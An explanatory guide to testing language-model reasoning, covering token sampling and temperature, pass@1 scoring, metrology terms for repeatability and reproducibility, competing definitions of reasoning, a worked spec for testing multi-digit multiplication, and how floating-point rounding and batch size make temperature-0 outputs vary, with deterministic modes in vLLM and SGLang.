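# How to test whether language-model reasoning is observable, measurable and reproducible

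## What happens when a language model is asked to reason

A language model is a computer program that calculates how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, given a piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write their replies by repeating this calculation and adding one token at a time. Since 2024, developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. These reasoning models are much better at mathematics than their predecessors. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts how an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem, in one shot in May 2026.

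A model needs to produce a correct proof only once, because mathematicians can check it, but most uses require more than a single success. Someone who plans to rely on a model for a thousand more problems wants to know whether it would solve the same problem again, whether rewording the problem would make it fail, and whether the steps it wrote down influenced its answer. One correct answer can't establish any of this, partly because the choice of each token can involve chance.

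### Choosing the next token

Given a prompt, the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. A formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities, and the temperature, a setting that the tester can usually choose, enters it as a divisor:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, with scores 2 and 1. At temperature 1, the first token's probability is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. At temperature 0.5, dividing by T doubles the scores to 4 and 2, and the first token's probability rises to 54.60 / 61.99, or about 88%. At temperature 2, it falls to about 62%. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software instead picks the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy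 decoding.

At any other temperature, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and has the model calculate new probabilities for the next position. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end. The softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so drawing from the full list can produce absurd continuations. Each one is very unlikely, but there are so many that one will eventually appear in a long text.

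*On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) describes two common remedies. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed a threshold p. If four candidates have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 and p is 0.9, top-p sampling keeps the first three, because the first two sum to only 0.85, and rescales their probabilities to about 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. The number of tokens kept varies from one position to the next; *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced the method, reports a range from one to a thousand. In its experiments, unrestricted sampling produced text that was much less probable than human text, while top-k sampling and always choosing the likeliest text produced text that was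 more probable than human text and lacked variety.

The draw depends on a random-number generator, and the seed is the number that starts the generator. The two tokens from the earlier example can be laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, the first token covers the stretch from 0 to 0.73 and the second covers the rest, so if the generator produces 0.80, the software picks the second token. At temperature 0.5, the boundary is at 0.88, so the software picks the first token for the same 0.80. Reusing a seed therefore reproduces the random numbers, but it reproduces the text only if everything else stays the same. Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so the seed has no effect, although small numerical differences in the computation can still make greedy outputs vary.

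A language model calculates the probabilities for each token from the text before it, so sampling "suppose" instead of "since" early on may lead to a different method and a different answer. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens per question, which gives them many points at which such a change can occur.

### From a prompting trick to reasoning models

In 2022 researchers found that language models gave better answers to simple logic and maths problems if the prompt included examples of written-out reasoning, or just the instruction to "think step by step". Later models were trained to write out their reasoning without being prompted to. The first was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. The text that such a model writes before its answer is called its trace, or chain of thought. The trace works as an addition to the prompt, because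 the probabilities of possible answers depend on both the question and everything the model has written since. Researchers still disagree about whether this counts as reasoning.

### One question, from prompt to grade

Consider the question "What are the last two digits of 7^2026?" The fourth power of 7 is 2401, which ends in 01. Since 2024 is a multiple of 4, 7^2024 also ends in 01. Multiplying by 7 twice more gives a number ending in 49.

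In a test, software wraps the question in a prompt. It usually adds an instruction, such as to put the final answer in a box, and the model's chat template. The template is a set of markers that separate the user's text from the model's. The model then generates a trace, followed by an answer. If the trace reaches the token limit first, the model may not give an answer. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that responses close to their limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong.

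Next, a separate program finds the box in the output and compares its contents with the reference answer. A program that compares character by character would reject "49.0", so Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend software that checks whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent. The program assigns a grade of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

This procedure grades the final answer without examining the trace. Suppose the model had written that the last two digits of the powers of 7 run 07, 49, 43, 01 and then repeat, that 2026 is even, and that the answer must be 49. The argument is invalid because half of the even powers end in 01, but the grade is still 1. A model could also carry out every step correctly, then put 94 in the box and get a grade of 0. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that researchers have seen both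 kinds of mismatch.

The usual summary of many such grades is pass@1, the average share of questions that the model answers correctly in one attempt. With N questions and K runs, where a run asks every question once, and with x_ij as the grade on question i in run j:

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} x_{ij}$$

The "1" in pass@1 is the number of attempts that count towards each success, not the number of runs. DeepSeek averaged 64 runs to report pass@1 for its R1 models, but the result is still an estimate of how the model does in a single try. On a test of 30 questions, such as the 2024 edition of the American mathematics competition AIME, one more correct answer in a single run raises that run's score by 3.3 percentage points.

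### What a tester can see and what a number captures

Whether a model's reasoning is observable depends on what evidence a tester can get. A tester can always see the prompt and the answer. If the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), a tester can also record the whole trace, the probability of every token and the calculations inside the model. Testers can see less of commercial models. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI has not published raw traces from its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same policy. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a trace summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model.

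Mossel (2026) argues that claims about reasoning cannot be refuted when outsiders are unable to search the training data to see whether a result was new, and when reports leave out the transcripts that would show how much a human contributed, as they often do. The objection seems strongest against claims of discovery. If the claim is only that a certain model scores 50% on certain questions under stated conditions, anyone who can run the same model could refute it if it were false. Even a complete trace is only text that the model produced, so its faithfulness, meaning the degree to which it reflects what determined the answer, needs a separate test.

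Whether reasoning is measurable depends on what a score stands for. In measurement science, the quantity somebody intends to measure is called the measurand, and a vague measurand limits how precise any result can be. JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012), the field's standard dictionary, uses the term definitional uncertainty for the part of the uncertainty that comes from the finite detail in a measurand's definition. This uncertainty is small for "pass@1 on these 30 questions, with this prompt, at temperature 0.6" but large for "ability to reason", and more runs do not reduce it, because the doubt is about what the runs measure. Psychologists would call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure.

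### Repeatability and reproducibility

The remaining question is whether a result recurs, and under which changes. Metrology has more exact terms for this than everyday language. JCGM defines precision as the closeness of agreement between repeated measurements of the same or similar objects under specified conditions. Repeatability is precision when the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location stay the same and the measurements are repeated within a short time. Reproducibility is precision when locations, operators and measuring systems differ. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) treats the two as opposite extremes, with results varying least under repeatability conditions and most under reproducibility conditions.

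To test a language model's repeatability, researchers give the same model version the same questions with the same prompt, settings, software, hardware and grading, and let only the random draws differ. A fixed seed would replay one set of draws, which is useful for finding software faults but doesn't show what other draws would have produced. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 different seeds each, the standard deviation of pass@1 ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points, and the variation was worst on tests of 30 or 40 questions. They also tested reproducibility by running unchanged models on five computing clusters, and scores on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points. Some of that difference may still be due to chance, since the test is so short.

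JCGM adds that a specification of reproducibility conditions should list what changed and what did not, as far as is practical. Anyone who calls a result "reproducible" should do the same, because a score may stay stable when the hardware changes but fall sharply when the prompt does. Both definitions also assume that the object being measured stays the same, or nearly so, which is not always true of commercial models. Mossel lists continuous updates among the reasons why claims about reasoning are hard to reproduce. If a provider replaces the model between two runs, the runs measure different objects, and a difference between their results is not evidence about the test's precision.

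The borrowed vocabulary does not fit perfectly. ISO restricts its standard to methods that give results on a continuous scale, whereas a single grade is either 0 or 1. Pass@1, an average of many grades, comes closer to a continuous scale. The terms look stable. The draft fourth edition of ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which went to a vote between April and July 2026, keeps both terms and adds a chapter on properties that have no numerical order.

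The same words have been used less consistently in computing. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes many of the field's journals and conference proceedings, awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* originally defined "Results Reproduced" to mean that another team had obtained the results without the authors' code and data, and "Results Replicated" to mean that the team had used them, at least in part. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that the society swapped the two definitions that year to match usage in other sciences. A "Results Reproduced" badge from 2019 therefore means that another team confirmed the results with a new implementation, while one from 2021 means that the team successfully reran the authors' materials. In what follows, repeatability means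 agreement under the same test conditions, and reproducibility means agreement when stated conditions change.

Reproducibility also depends on whether the score, the correct answers or the reasoning is supposed to recur. Suppose a model answers only questions 1 and 2 of a four-question test correctly in the first run, and only questions 3 and 4 in the second. Pass@1 is 50% both times, but the model answered no question correctly twice. Or suppose it answers 49 to the question about powers of 7 in both runs, once through the sound argument and once through the bad one about even numbers. The correct answer has recurred, but the reasoning, as far as the trace shows it, has not.

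### Consistently wrong

Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee that the result is true. ISO notes that precision "does not relate to the true value". It uses a separate term, trueness, for how close the average result is to the true value, and accuracy requires both trueness and precision.

Suppose a model answers 01 to the question about 7^2026 in each of 20 runs, because it always stops at the multiple of 4 and leaves out the two remaining factors. Its answers agree completely, but its solve rate, the probability that it answers the question correctly under these conditions, appears to be near zero. The test has worked, because it has revealed a reliable failure in the model.

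A fault in the test can also produce consistent results. If the model answers 49.0 every time and the grading program accepts only "49", all 20 runs get a grade of 0, and the score is repeatable but wrong. Metrologists call this a systematic error, one that stays constant or varies predictably when the measurement is repeated. Twenty more runs would not expose it, and neither would a second laboratory using the same grading program. Someone has to compare the model's answers with the grades to find it.

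## Defining reasoning before measuring it

A reasoning test has construct validity if its scores reflect reasoning, but nobody can judge that until the testers define reasoning, and many don't. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), found that 78.2% of the articles it covered defined what they set out to measure, and that 47.8% of those definitions were contested. So only about two in five articles gave a definition that researchers broadly agree on. Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks.

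The choice of definition can change a score substantially. *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* treats reasoning as a dialectic, in which a model has to respond to a challenge to its answer and combine the competing views. Scored this way, GPT-5-chat lost more than 40 points out of 100 on GSM, a set of school mathematics problems. The drop will not concern readers who doubt that such problems require dialectical reasoning.

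A definition can also be too broad to test. Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* defines reasoning as drawing conclusions by generating inferences from observations. That may be enough for a general discussion, but a model that gives a wrong answer has also drawn a conclusion, so neither right nor wrong answers could contradict the claim that it reasons. Lawrence and Maasch (2026), in *Position*, call for operational definitions, which describe a thing by the procedures people could use to observe and measure it. In their example, from the American Psychological Association, a psychologist might define anxiety as a test score or as activation of the sympathetic nervous system. The two measures could give conflicting results for the same patient, so the psychologist has to defend the choice.

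Researchers have proposed several such definitions of reasoning. For each one, it helps to ask what would count as evidence that a model is not reasoning, and whether people would meet the definition.

### Reasoning as rule application

Lawrence and Maasch define reasoning as a process of selecting rules and applying them to prior beliefs and current evidence, which produces updated beliefs. They write the reasoner's state at step t as

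$$S_t = \langle B_t, E_t, R_t \rangle$$

where B_t stands for the current beliefs (the conclusions so far), E_t for the evidence received from outside, and R_t for the available rules. Each step applies one rule r:

$$B_t = r(B_{t-1}, E_t), \qquad r \in R_{t-1}$$

Meta rules can change the rule set itself, so a system may learn new rules as it goes.

In the example about the last two digits of 7^2026, the evidence is the question itself. One rule might be "to get the last two digits of the next power, multiply the current last two digits by 7 and keep the last two digits of the result". Starting from the belief that 7^2024 ends in 01, applying the rule once gives 07 for 7^2025, and applying it again gives 49 for 7^2026.

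Lawrence and Maasch call a step valid if it results from applying a rule in the set exactly. A valid step is also sound if the beliefs, rules and evidence are true. Suppose a model uses the false rule that every even power of 7 ends in 49. If it applies this rule exactly to 7^2026, it gets the right answer, and the step is valid but unsound because the rule is false.

Lawrence and Maasch use the term "reasoning zombie" for a system that talks like a reasoner but lacks the internal mechanisms for valid steps. The name comes from a thought experiment about beings that behave as if they were conscious but have no inner experience. They believe that imperfect reasoning zombies already exist and that researchers can often tell them from reasoners. A perfect one, which would behave like a reasoner in all circumstances, remains theoretical. No behavioural test could expose it, so detecting one would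 require evidence from inside the model.

Under this definition, whether a wrong answer counts against a model depends on which rules are chosen. Lawrence and Maasch accept that a program that answers "4" to every question reasons validly, because it always applies its one rule. They say the same of a simple next-token predictor that follows its probability formulas exactly. If those formulas are the rules, almost any working language model reasons, and no wrong answer could be evidence against that. The definition becomes testable once a researcher names the rules in advance, such as those of long multiplication, because a single misapplied step then counts against the claim that the model reasons.

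### Whether people apply rules exactly

Lawrence and Maasch require exact execution: "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". Someone who forgets to carry a 1 fails that requirement, and most people sometimes make such mistakes. Lawrence and Maasch make no claims about natural intelligence, but a definition that excluded much human reasoning would be an odd standard for machines.

Philosophers disagree about how much a rule-based definition of reasoning would exclude. *What Reasoning Might Be* rejects the field's dominant assumption that reasoning is essentially rule following, arguing that reasoning must reflect the reasoner's own take on the evidence. *The Parameters of Educability* (2024) expresses doubt that anyone has a satisfactory definition of human reasoning. People also reason inductively, from past cases to new ones, and abductively, from an observation to its most likely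 explanation. A doctor may recognise a disease from a handful of symptoms without being able to state any rule.

Part of the objection can be answered. Exact rules can deal with uncertain matters. One of Lawrence and Maasch's own examples is Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of a hypothesis when new data arrive. Lawrence and Maasch also accept that people or machines can learn rules, revise them and reach false conclusions by following them. Exactness seems the right requirement for deduction. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) points out that every step of a deduction has to be correct, and *Reasoning, Rules, and Representation* (2018) cites the philosopher Paul Boghossian's view that denying the role of rules in deduction seems "unintelligible".

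The answer works less well for the doctor. The definition excludes nothing if every diagnosis counts as the exact application of some unstated rule, because a mistake then counts as the exact application of a faulty rule. It seems more useful to treat exactness as a property of individual steps. A tester can then report how often a person or a model gets a step right, without deciding whether either is a reasoner.

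Lawrence and Maasch also answer the objection from machine learning that hand-written rule systems have already failed and that larger models will be enough. They reply that a system can learn its rules from data, that symbolic software still succeeds in mathematics, and that nobody knows whether larger models will be enough. OpenAI's proof for the unit distance problem does not affect the first point but somewhat weakens the second, because Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI indicated to Quanta Magazine that the model had worked without a symbolic proof checker.

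### Reasoning as search

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, build on John Locke, who wrote that when the mind cannot compare two ideas directly, it searches for other ideas to connect them. They describe reasoning as a chain of states,

$$s_1 = f_1(x), \quad s_2 = f_2(s_1), \quad \ldots, \quad s_k = f_k(s_{k-1})$$

where x is the problem and each operation f_t depends on the state before it. The process stops at the first state that passes a stopping test, H(x, s_k) = 1. Someone who looks for the smallest prime factor of 94 by trying 2, 3, 5 and so on stops after one trial. For 91 the same search takes four.

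A language model uses a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't carry out an open-ended search within a single token. Writing down intermediate results lets it continue the search over more steps. This is why Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to examine traces.

They distinguish reasoning from memorization, the near-exact reproduction of text, and from comprehension, which they define as answering from learned associations. One of their examples is the question of where Sammy might go to find people. A model can answer it by association alone, by linking "people" to the option "populated areas".

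Under this definition, it would count against a model if it spent no more steps on hard problems than on easy ones. Nwadike and colleagues propose to measure accuracy at K different token or step limits, b_1 to b_K, and average the results:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{Acc}(b_k)$$

A model that scores 20%, 60% and 85% at three limits averages 55%. That average alone is poor evidence of search, since a model that memorized every answer could score 100% at every limit. The tester also has to compare easy problems with hard ones.

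Under this definition, people solving a difficult puzzle would be reasoning, but their quick judgements would count as comprehension. The category can also depend on what a model has seen before. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason about the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may complete a familiar pattern. Outsiders without access to the training data often cannot tell which the model is doing. Newly generated problems help, but they can still follow a familiar pattern.

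Lawrence and Maasch reject search as a definition of reasoning, because a program can follow a fixed procedure without searching for anything. They quote the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who associated search with discovery and reasoning with proof. In long multiplication, for example, the procedure fixes each next step, and the number of steps depends only on the length of the numbers. A model that multiplied perfectly would therefore be reasoning if reasoning means applying rules exactly, but hardly if it means searching.

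### Reasoning as reliable success

*Language and Thought* (2025) places less emphasis on mechanisms and counts a system as succeeding at general reasoning if it regularly makes reasonably good inferences, by more than memorization, across many of the domains in which people reason. Kempt and Lavie (2026) defend a related position in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* They argue that a model that imitates thinking aloud, tests the resulting paths and corrects itself is performing one form of reasoning, although a brittle one, because the model lacks common sense and grounding in the world.

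A model's failure on new problems would count against the claim that it reasons. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that even moderately sized models solve 60–70% of standard problems in BlocksWorld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, helped by action names that are common in training text. In Mystery BlocksWorld, which disguises the names but keeps the structure, models trained to follow instructions solve almost none, so their success on the standard problems evidently depended on the familiar names.

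People meet this standard easily because it refers to domains in which they can already reason. It is also the easiest standard to test from outside, but it is hard to decide how new a problem must be. *Language and Thought* excludes only cases where the prompt and output appear together in the training data as a single sequence. A model that copied a known solution and changed one number would therefore pass, though Nwadike and colleagues would probably call that comprehension. Success alone also cannot distinguish a reasoner from a perfect reasoning zombie. A behaviourist may reply that a difference that never affects behaviour is not worth testing for.

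### The case for another word

In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) recommends replacing the term "reasoning" with "inference", in its statistical sense. Højer describes a language model as a Markov kernel, meaning that its next-token probabilities depend only on the text so far, up to a maximum length. Højer argues that training fits these probabilities to data without enforcing logic, so outputs that look logical reflect regularities in the data.

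The Markov description alone doesn't show whether a language model reasons. Lawrence and Maasch describe a next-token predictor in similar terms and call what it does valid reasoning. A computer running a theorem prover also moves to its next state based on its current one. Højer's better argument is that training doesn't guarantee consistency, a property testers can check.

Højer defines two measures for this. The first compares a model's probabilities after two logically equivalent prompts, using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If a model gives 49 a probability of 0.9 and 43 a probability of 0.1 after one wording, but 0.7 and 0.3 after another, the distance is (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2. The second measure is how far the probability of a logically required conclusion falls short of 1. With a reasoning model, it makes more sense to compare final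 answers than next tokens, because two good traces can begin with different words.

People would not get perfect scores either. Højer cites the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for the principle that irrelevant changes should not affect a rational decision, but their experiments showed that people's choices change when the same options are described differently. Even a perfect score would not change Højer's conclusion about language models, because Højer holds that the scores reflect only how stable the kernel is. No test score could therefore refute the thesis, which is a proposal about vocabulary.

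Vocabulary still matters to a tester. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized colleagues for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND", according to Quanta Magazine. He advised them to call the part "G0034" and then try to convince somebody that it implemented some part of understanding. Testers can apply the same exercise to a claim about reasoning, which isn't ready for testing if it means nothing without the word "reasoning".

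### Process and product

In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, an old problem in quantum computing. The theorem implies that, for most random inputs, quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data than classical computers need. The Quantum Insider (2026) reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the company's AI system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof had a certificate from Lean, software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

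The proof would be just as correct if the system had found it by luck. Lean checks the proof itself, and people need only confirm that the formal statement expresses the conjecture they intended. A successful check doesn't show whether the system would prove the next conjecture, or whether its written notes led it to this proof.

Researchers differ over how much that matters. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to discuss what models can do than how they do it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wants models to get the right answers for the right reasons, so that people can trust them in fields where their answers are harder to check. Lawrence and Maasch think good performance is enough for some purposes, even from a reasoning zombie. But they want evidence about the process where inputs are unusual, attackers are active or mistakes are dangerous,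 because benchmarks cover a limited range of cases.

They also say that every use requiring correct results needs a guarantee that the process is valid. That claim is too strong if "the process" means the model alone. The company's system came with no such guarantee, and Lean verified its results afterwards. The requirement is more convincing if the process includes the checker, or if nobody will check the answers.

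Lawrence and Maasch also provide a reporting checklist of 23 items in four parts.

| Part | Items | What researchers should report |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | 9 | A formal definition for the domain, with reasoning as a process distinct from its output; the rules, beliefs, evidence and state; how the system selects its steps |
| Process validity | 6 | What makes a step valid; where the rules come from; possible errors; whether exact application has a proof or only experimental support |
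| Evaluation | 2 | Why the test measures reasoning as defined; results for both the process and the output |
| Use and trust | 6 | Uses, limits and possible harms; whether traces reflect the internal process; whether the system does more than ordinary machine-learning inference; findings stated without exaggeration |

An outside tester cannot complete the whole checklist for a commercial model. One item is whether each new belief provably comes from applying rules exactly, which the tester cannot prove. The checklist allows a hypothesis instead of a proof, and the tester can still test the product without either.

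### A specification for multi-digit multiplication

Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that people want an AI system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call it reasoning. Multiplication is a good test of this because everyone agrees on the rules, and a program can generate new problems and check the answers.

Suppose the tester forbids calculators and other tools, and asks the model to show each step of its working before the final number. The problems multiply two numbers of equal length, from 2 to 8 digits. The specification keeps the answers apart from the working:

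| | Answers | Written working |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Pass@1 is at least 95% at every length | At least 90% of solutions contain no false step |
| Observable | The final number, compared with the exact product | Every equation, which a program recalculates |
| Changes under which it should hold | New random numbers, swapped factors, reworded instructions, new seeds | The same changes, and any correct method of multiplying |
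| Refuting result | Pass@1 below 95% at any length, by more than chance would explain | A share below 90%, by more than chance would explain |

The thresholds are examples, and someone who planned to use the answers without checking them would set them higher. The tester must choose them before seeing any results. Neither column tests faithfulness, and if the developer hides the trace, the tester can check only the working in the visible reply.

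For 347 × 286, a correct solution could contain these five steps:

- 347 × 6 = 2,082
- 347 × 80 = 27,760
- 347 × 200 = 69,400
- 2,082 + 27,760 = 29,842
- 29,842 + 69,400 = 99,242

Suppose the model writes 27,660 in the second step and 2,082 + 27,660 = 29,842 in the fourth. The two errors cancel, so the final answer is still 99,242 and gets a grade of 1, although only three of the five steps are correct.

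Nwadike and colleagues have two measures that would reveal this. Let the solution to problem j have T_j steps, of which c_j are correct. The step validity rate (SVR) averages the share of correct steps over all N problems:

$$\text{SVR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{c_j}{T_j}$$

The verified solution rate is the share of solutions without a single false step, those with c_j = T_j.

If a test consisted of one fully correct solution and the one with the cancelling errors, pass@1 would be 100%, the step validity rate would be (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 80%, and the verified solution rate would be 50%. The 90% claim refers to the verified solution rate.

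The range of lengths makes memorization a poor explanation for success. A model's training data might conceivably include all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, but there are about 8.1 quadrillion pairs of eight-digit numbers. Longer numbers also allow more errors. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes n² single-digit multiplications, so 9 for three digits and 64 for eight. If a model got each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and made no mistakes in adding, it would answer 0.99⁹ ≈ 91% of the three-digit problems correctly and 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 53% of the eight-digit ones. To reach 95% at eight digits, it would need to get about 99.92% of the single-digit multiplications right.

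A person or machine that follows a rule almost exactly would therefore still become less accurate as the numbers get longer. Such a decline would refute the 95% claim, but it wouldn't show that the model had no procedure. If pass@1 falls much faster than the single-step error rate predicts, random slips can't fully explain the decline, and the tester should check whether the model changes its method or runs out of tokens on longer numbers.

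## Fixing and recording the test conditions

Setting the temperature to 0 stops the software from making random draws, but the same prompt can still produce different text because the token scores can change slightly from one request to the next.

### Why temperature 0 can give different text

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1,230 + 4 = 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. The same thing happens in double precision, a format that keeps about 16 digits:

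$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0$$

$$0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first line, the 0.1 disappears because it is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰. This example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. The company also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

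A language model's token scores can depend on how many other people are using the server. The scores come from a long series of sums, many with thousands of terms, and the order of addition can change with the number of users' requests that the server processes together in a batch. When a batch is large, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can work through whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum into parts, give them to different cores and combine the results. In the three-digit example, one core working from left to right would get 1,230, but if a second core added the two 4s, the total would be 1,240.

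This usually has no effect on the text, because the most probable token is far ahead of the others, but it matters when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two answers to the same question were identical up to a certain word. For that word, one calculation gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picked "know" in one answer and "have" in the other, and all later probabilities depended on that word.

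To see how often outputs differ at temperature 0, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged in the middle of a sentence about Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

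Yuan and colleagues attribute such differences to the order in which parallel threads carry out their work. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this explanation is incomplete. The company multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. It adds that the calculations behind a token don't normally involve any operation whose result depends on which core finishes first, so a server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same outputs. Yuan and colleagues changed the batch size and the GPUs, so their measurements fit this account too. This helps testers because software can fix the order of addition.

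### How much the number format matters

Most models run in 16-bit number formats, which save memory and time. BF16 keeps 7 binary digits after the leading one, FP16 keeps 10 and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23. Between 16 and 32, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, so token scores of 20.03 and 20.05 would both round to 20 and tie. FP16 can represent multiples of 1/64 in that range, so the two scores would stay different.

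Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. This table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the setups on AIME 2024, in percentage points:

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning model) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning model) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
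| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

Nine points on AIME is about three questions. The largest spread is within the range that Hochlehnert and colleagues found when they changed seeds, so changing the hardware at temperature 0 can affect scores about as much as resampling. Hardware may also explain some of the differences they saw between computing clusters. The reasoning models varied more than the others, probably because their traces are longer and often have near-ties between candidate tokens. For the first model in the table, running in BF16, the standard deviation of response length on each AIME question averaged about 9,200 tokens.

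Accuracy was more stable than the wording of the responses. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, more than 90% of the same model's BF16 responses diverged between setups, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only 1.04 points. In FP32, 2.2% of the responses diverged.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared runs on the same hardware, changing only the number format. Repeated runs in one format were identical, but 49–100% of the outputs differed between BF16 and FP16, depending on the model and the test. In one experiment, the small model TinyLlama gave different responses to 59 of 100 school mathematics problems. In 30 of those cases, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16.

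Outputs with different text can still get the same grade. On a set of programming problems, only 26.2% of Qwen2.5-3B's outputs were identical in both formats, but 97.6% got the same result when Du and colleagues ran the code. On school mathematics problems, however, changing the format changed whether the model's final answer was correct in 19% of cases. Someone who repeats a test should therefore count matching texts and matching grades separately.

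Rounding can also change the output when sampling with a fixed seed. If it shifts the boundary between two tokens' intervals on the line from 0 to 1 by 0.0001, the choice changes only when the random number falls in that gap, a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the risk were the same at every token, a text of 100 tokens would diverge about 1% of the time and a trace of 10,000 tokens about 63% of the time.

Averaging over many runs reduces the variation between setups. When Yuan and colleagues averaged 64 sampled runs on AIME, the standard deviation of pass@1 between setups was below one point for every model and numerical format. They attribute most of that spread to limited precision, but random sampling alone could cause a standard deviation of up to about 1.1 points with 30 questions and 64 runs. One of the reasoning models also varied more in FP32 than in BF16, which is easier to explain by chance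 than by rounding.

Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several sampled runs if the tester has enough compute, and using FP32 for a single greedy run. FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. They also propose LayerCast, a compromise that stores the model's weights in BF16 but converts them to FP32 for each calculation. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of responses diverged between setups.

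### Deterministic modes

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to make the order of addition independent of the batch size, a property called batch invariance. To add 1,000 numbers, ordinary software may split them into as many equal parts as will keep the cores busy, such as four parts of 250, and the number of parts can change with the load. The batch-invariant version always uses parts of a fixed size, such as three of 256 and a last one of 232, so the boundaries stay in the same places. With this change, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

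Deterministic inference is slower. In one test, 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds without it, 55 seconds with it and 42 seconds with an improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for its own implementation.

SGLang and vLLM are two widely used programs for running downloadable models. In late 2026 both offer a deterministic mode, which testers have to switch on:

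| | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| How to switch it on | Set the environment variable `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT` to 1 | Start the server with `--enable-deterministic-inference` |
| Status and support | In beta; runs on many NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors | Works with six implementations of attention, one of the model's main calculations |
| Sampling above temperature 0 | Repeatable with a fixed seed | Repeatable; the seed is 42 unless the request sets another |

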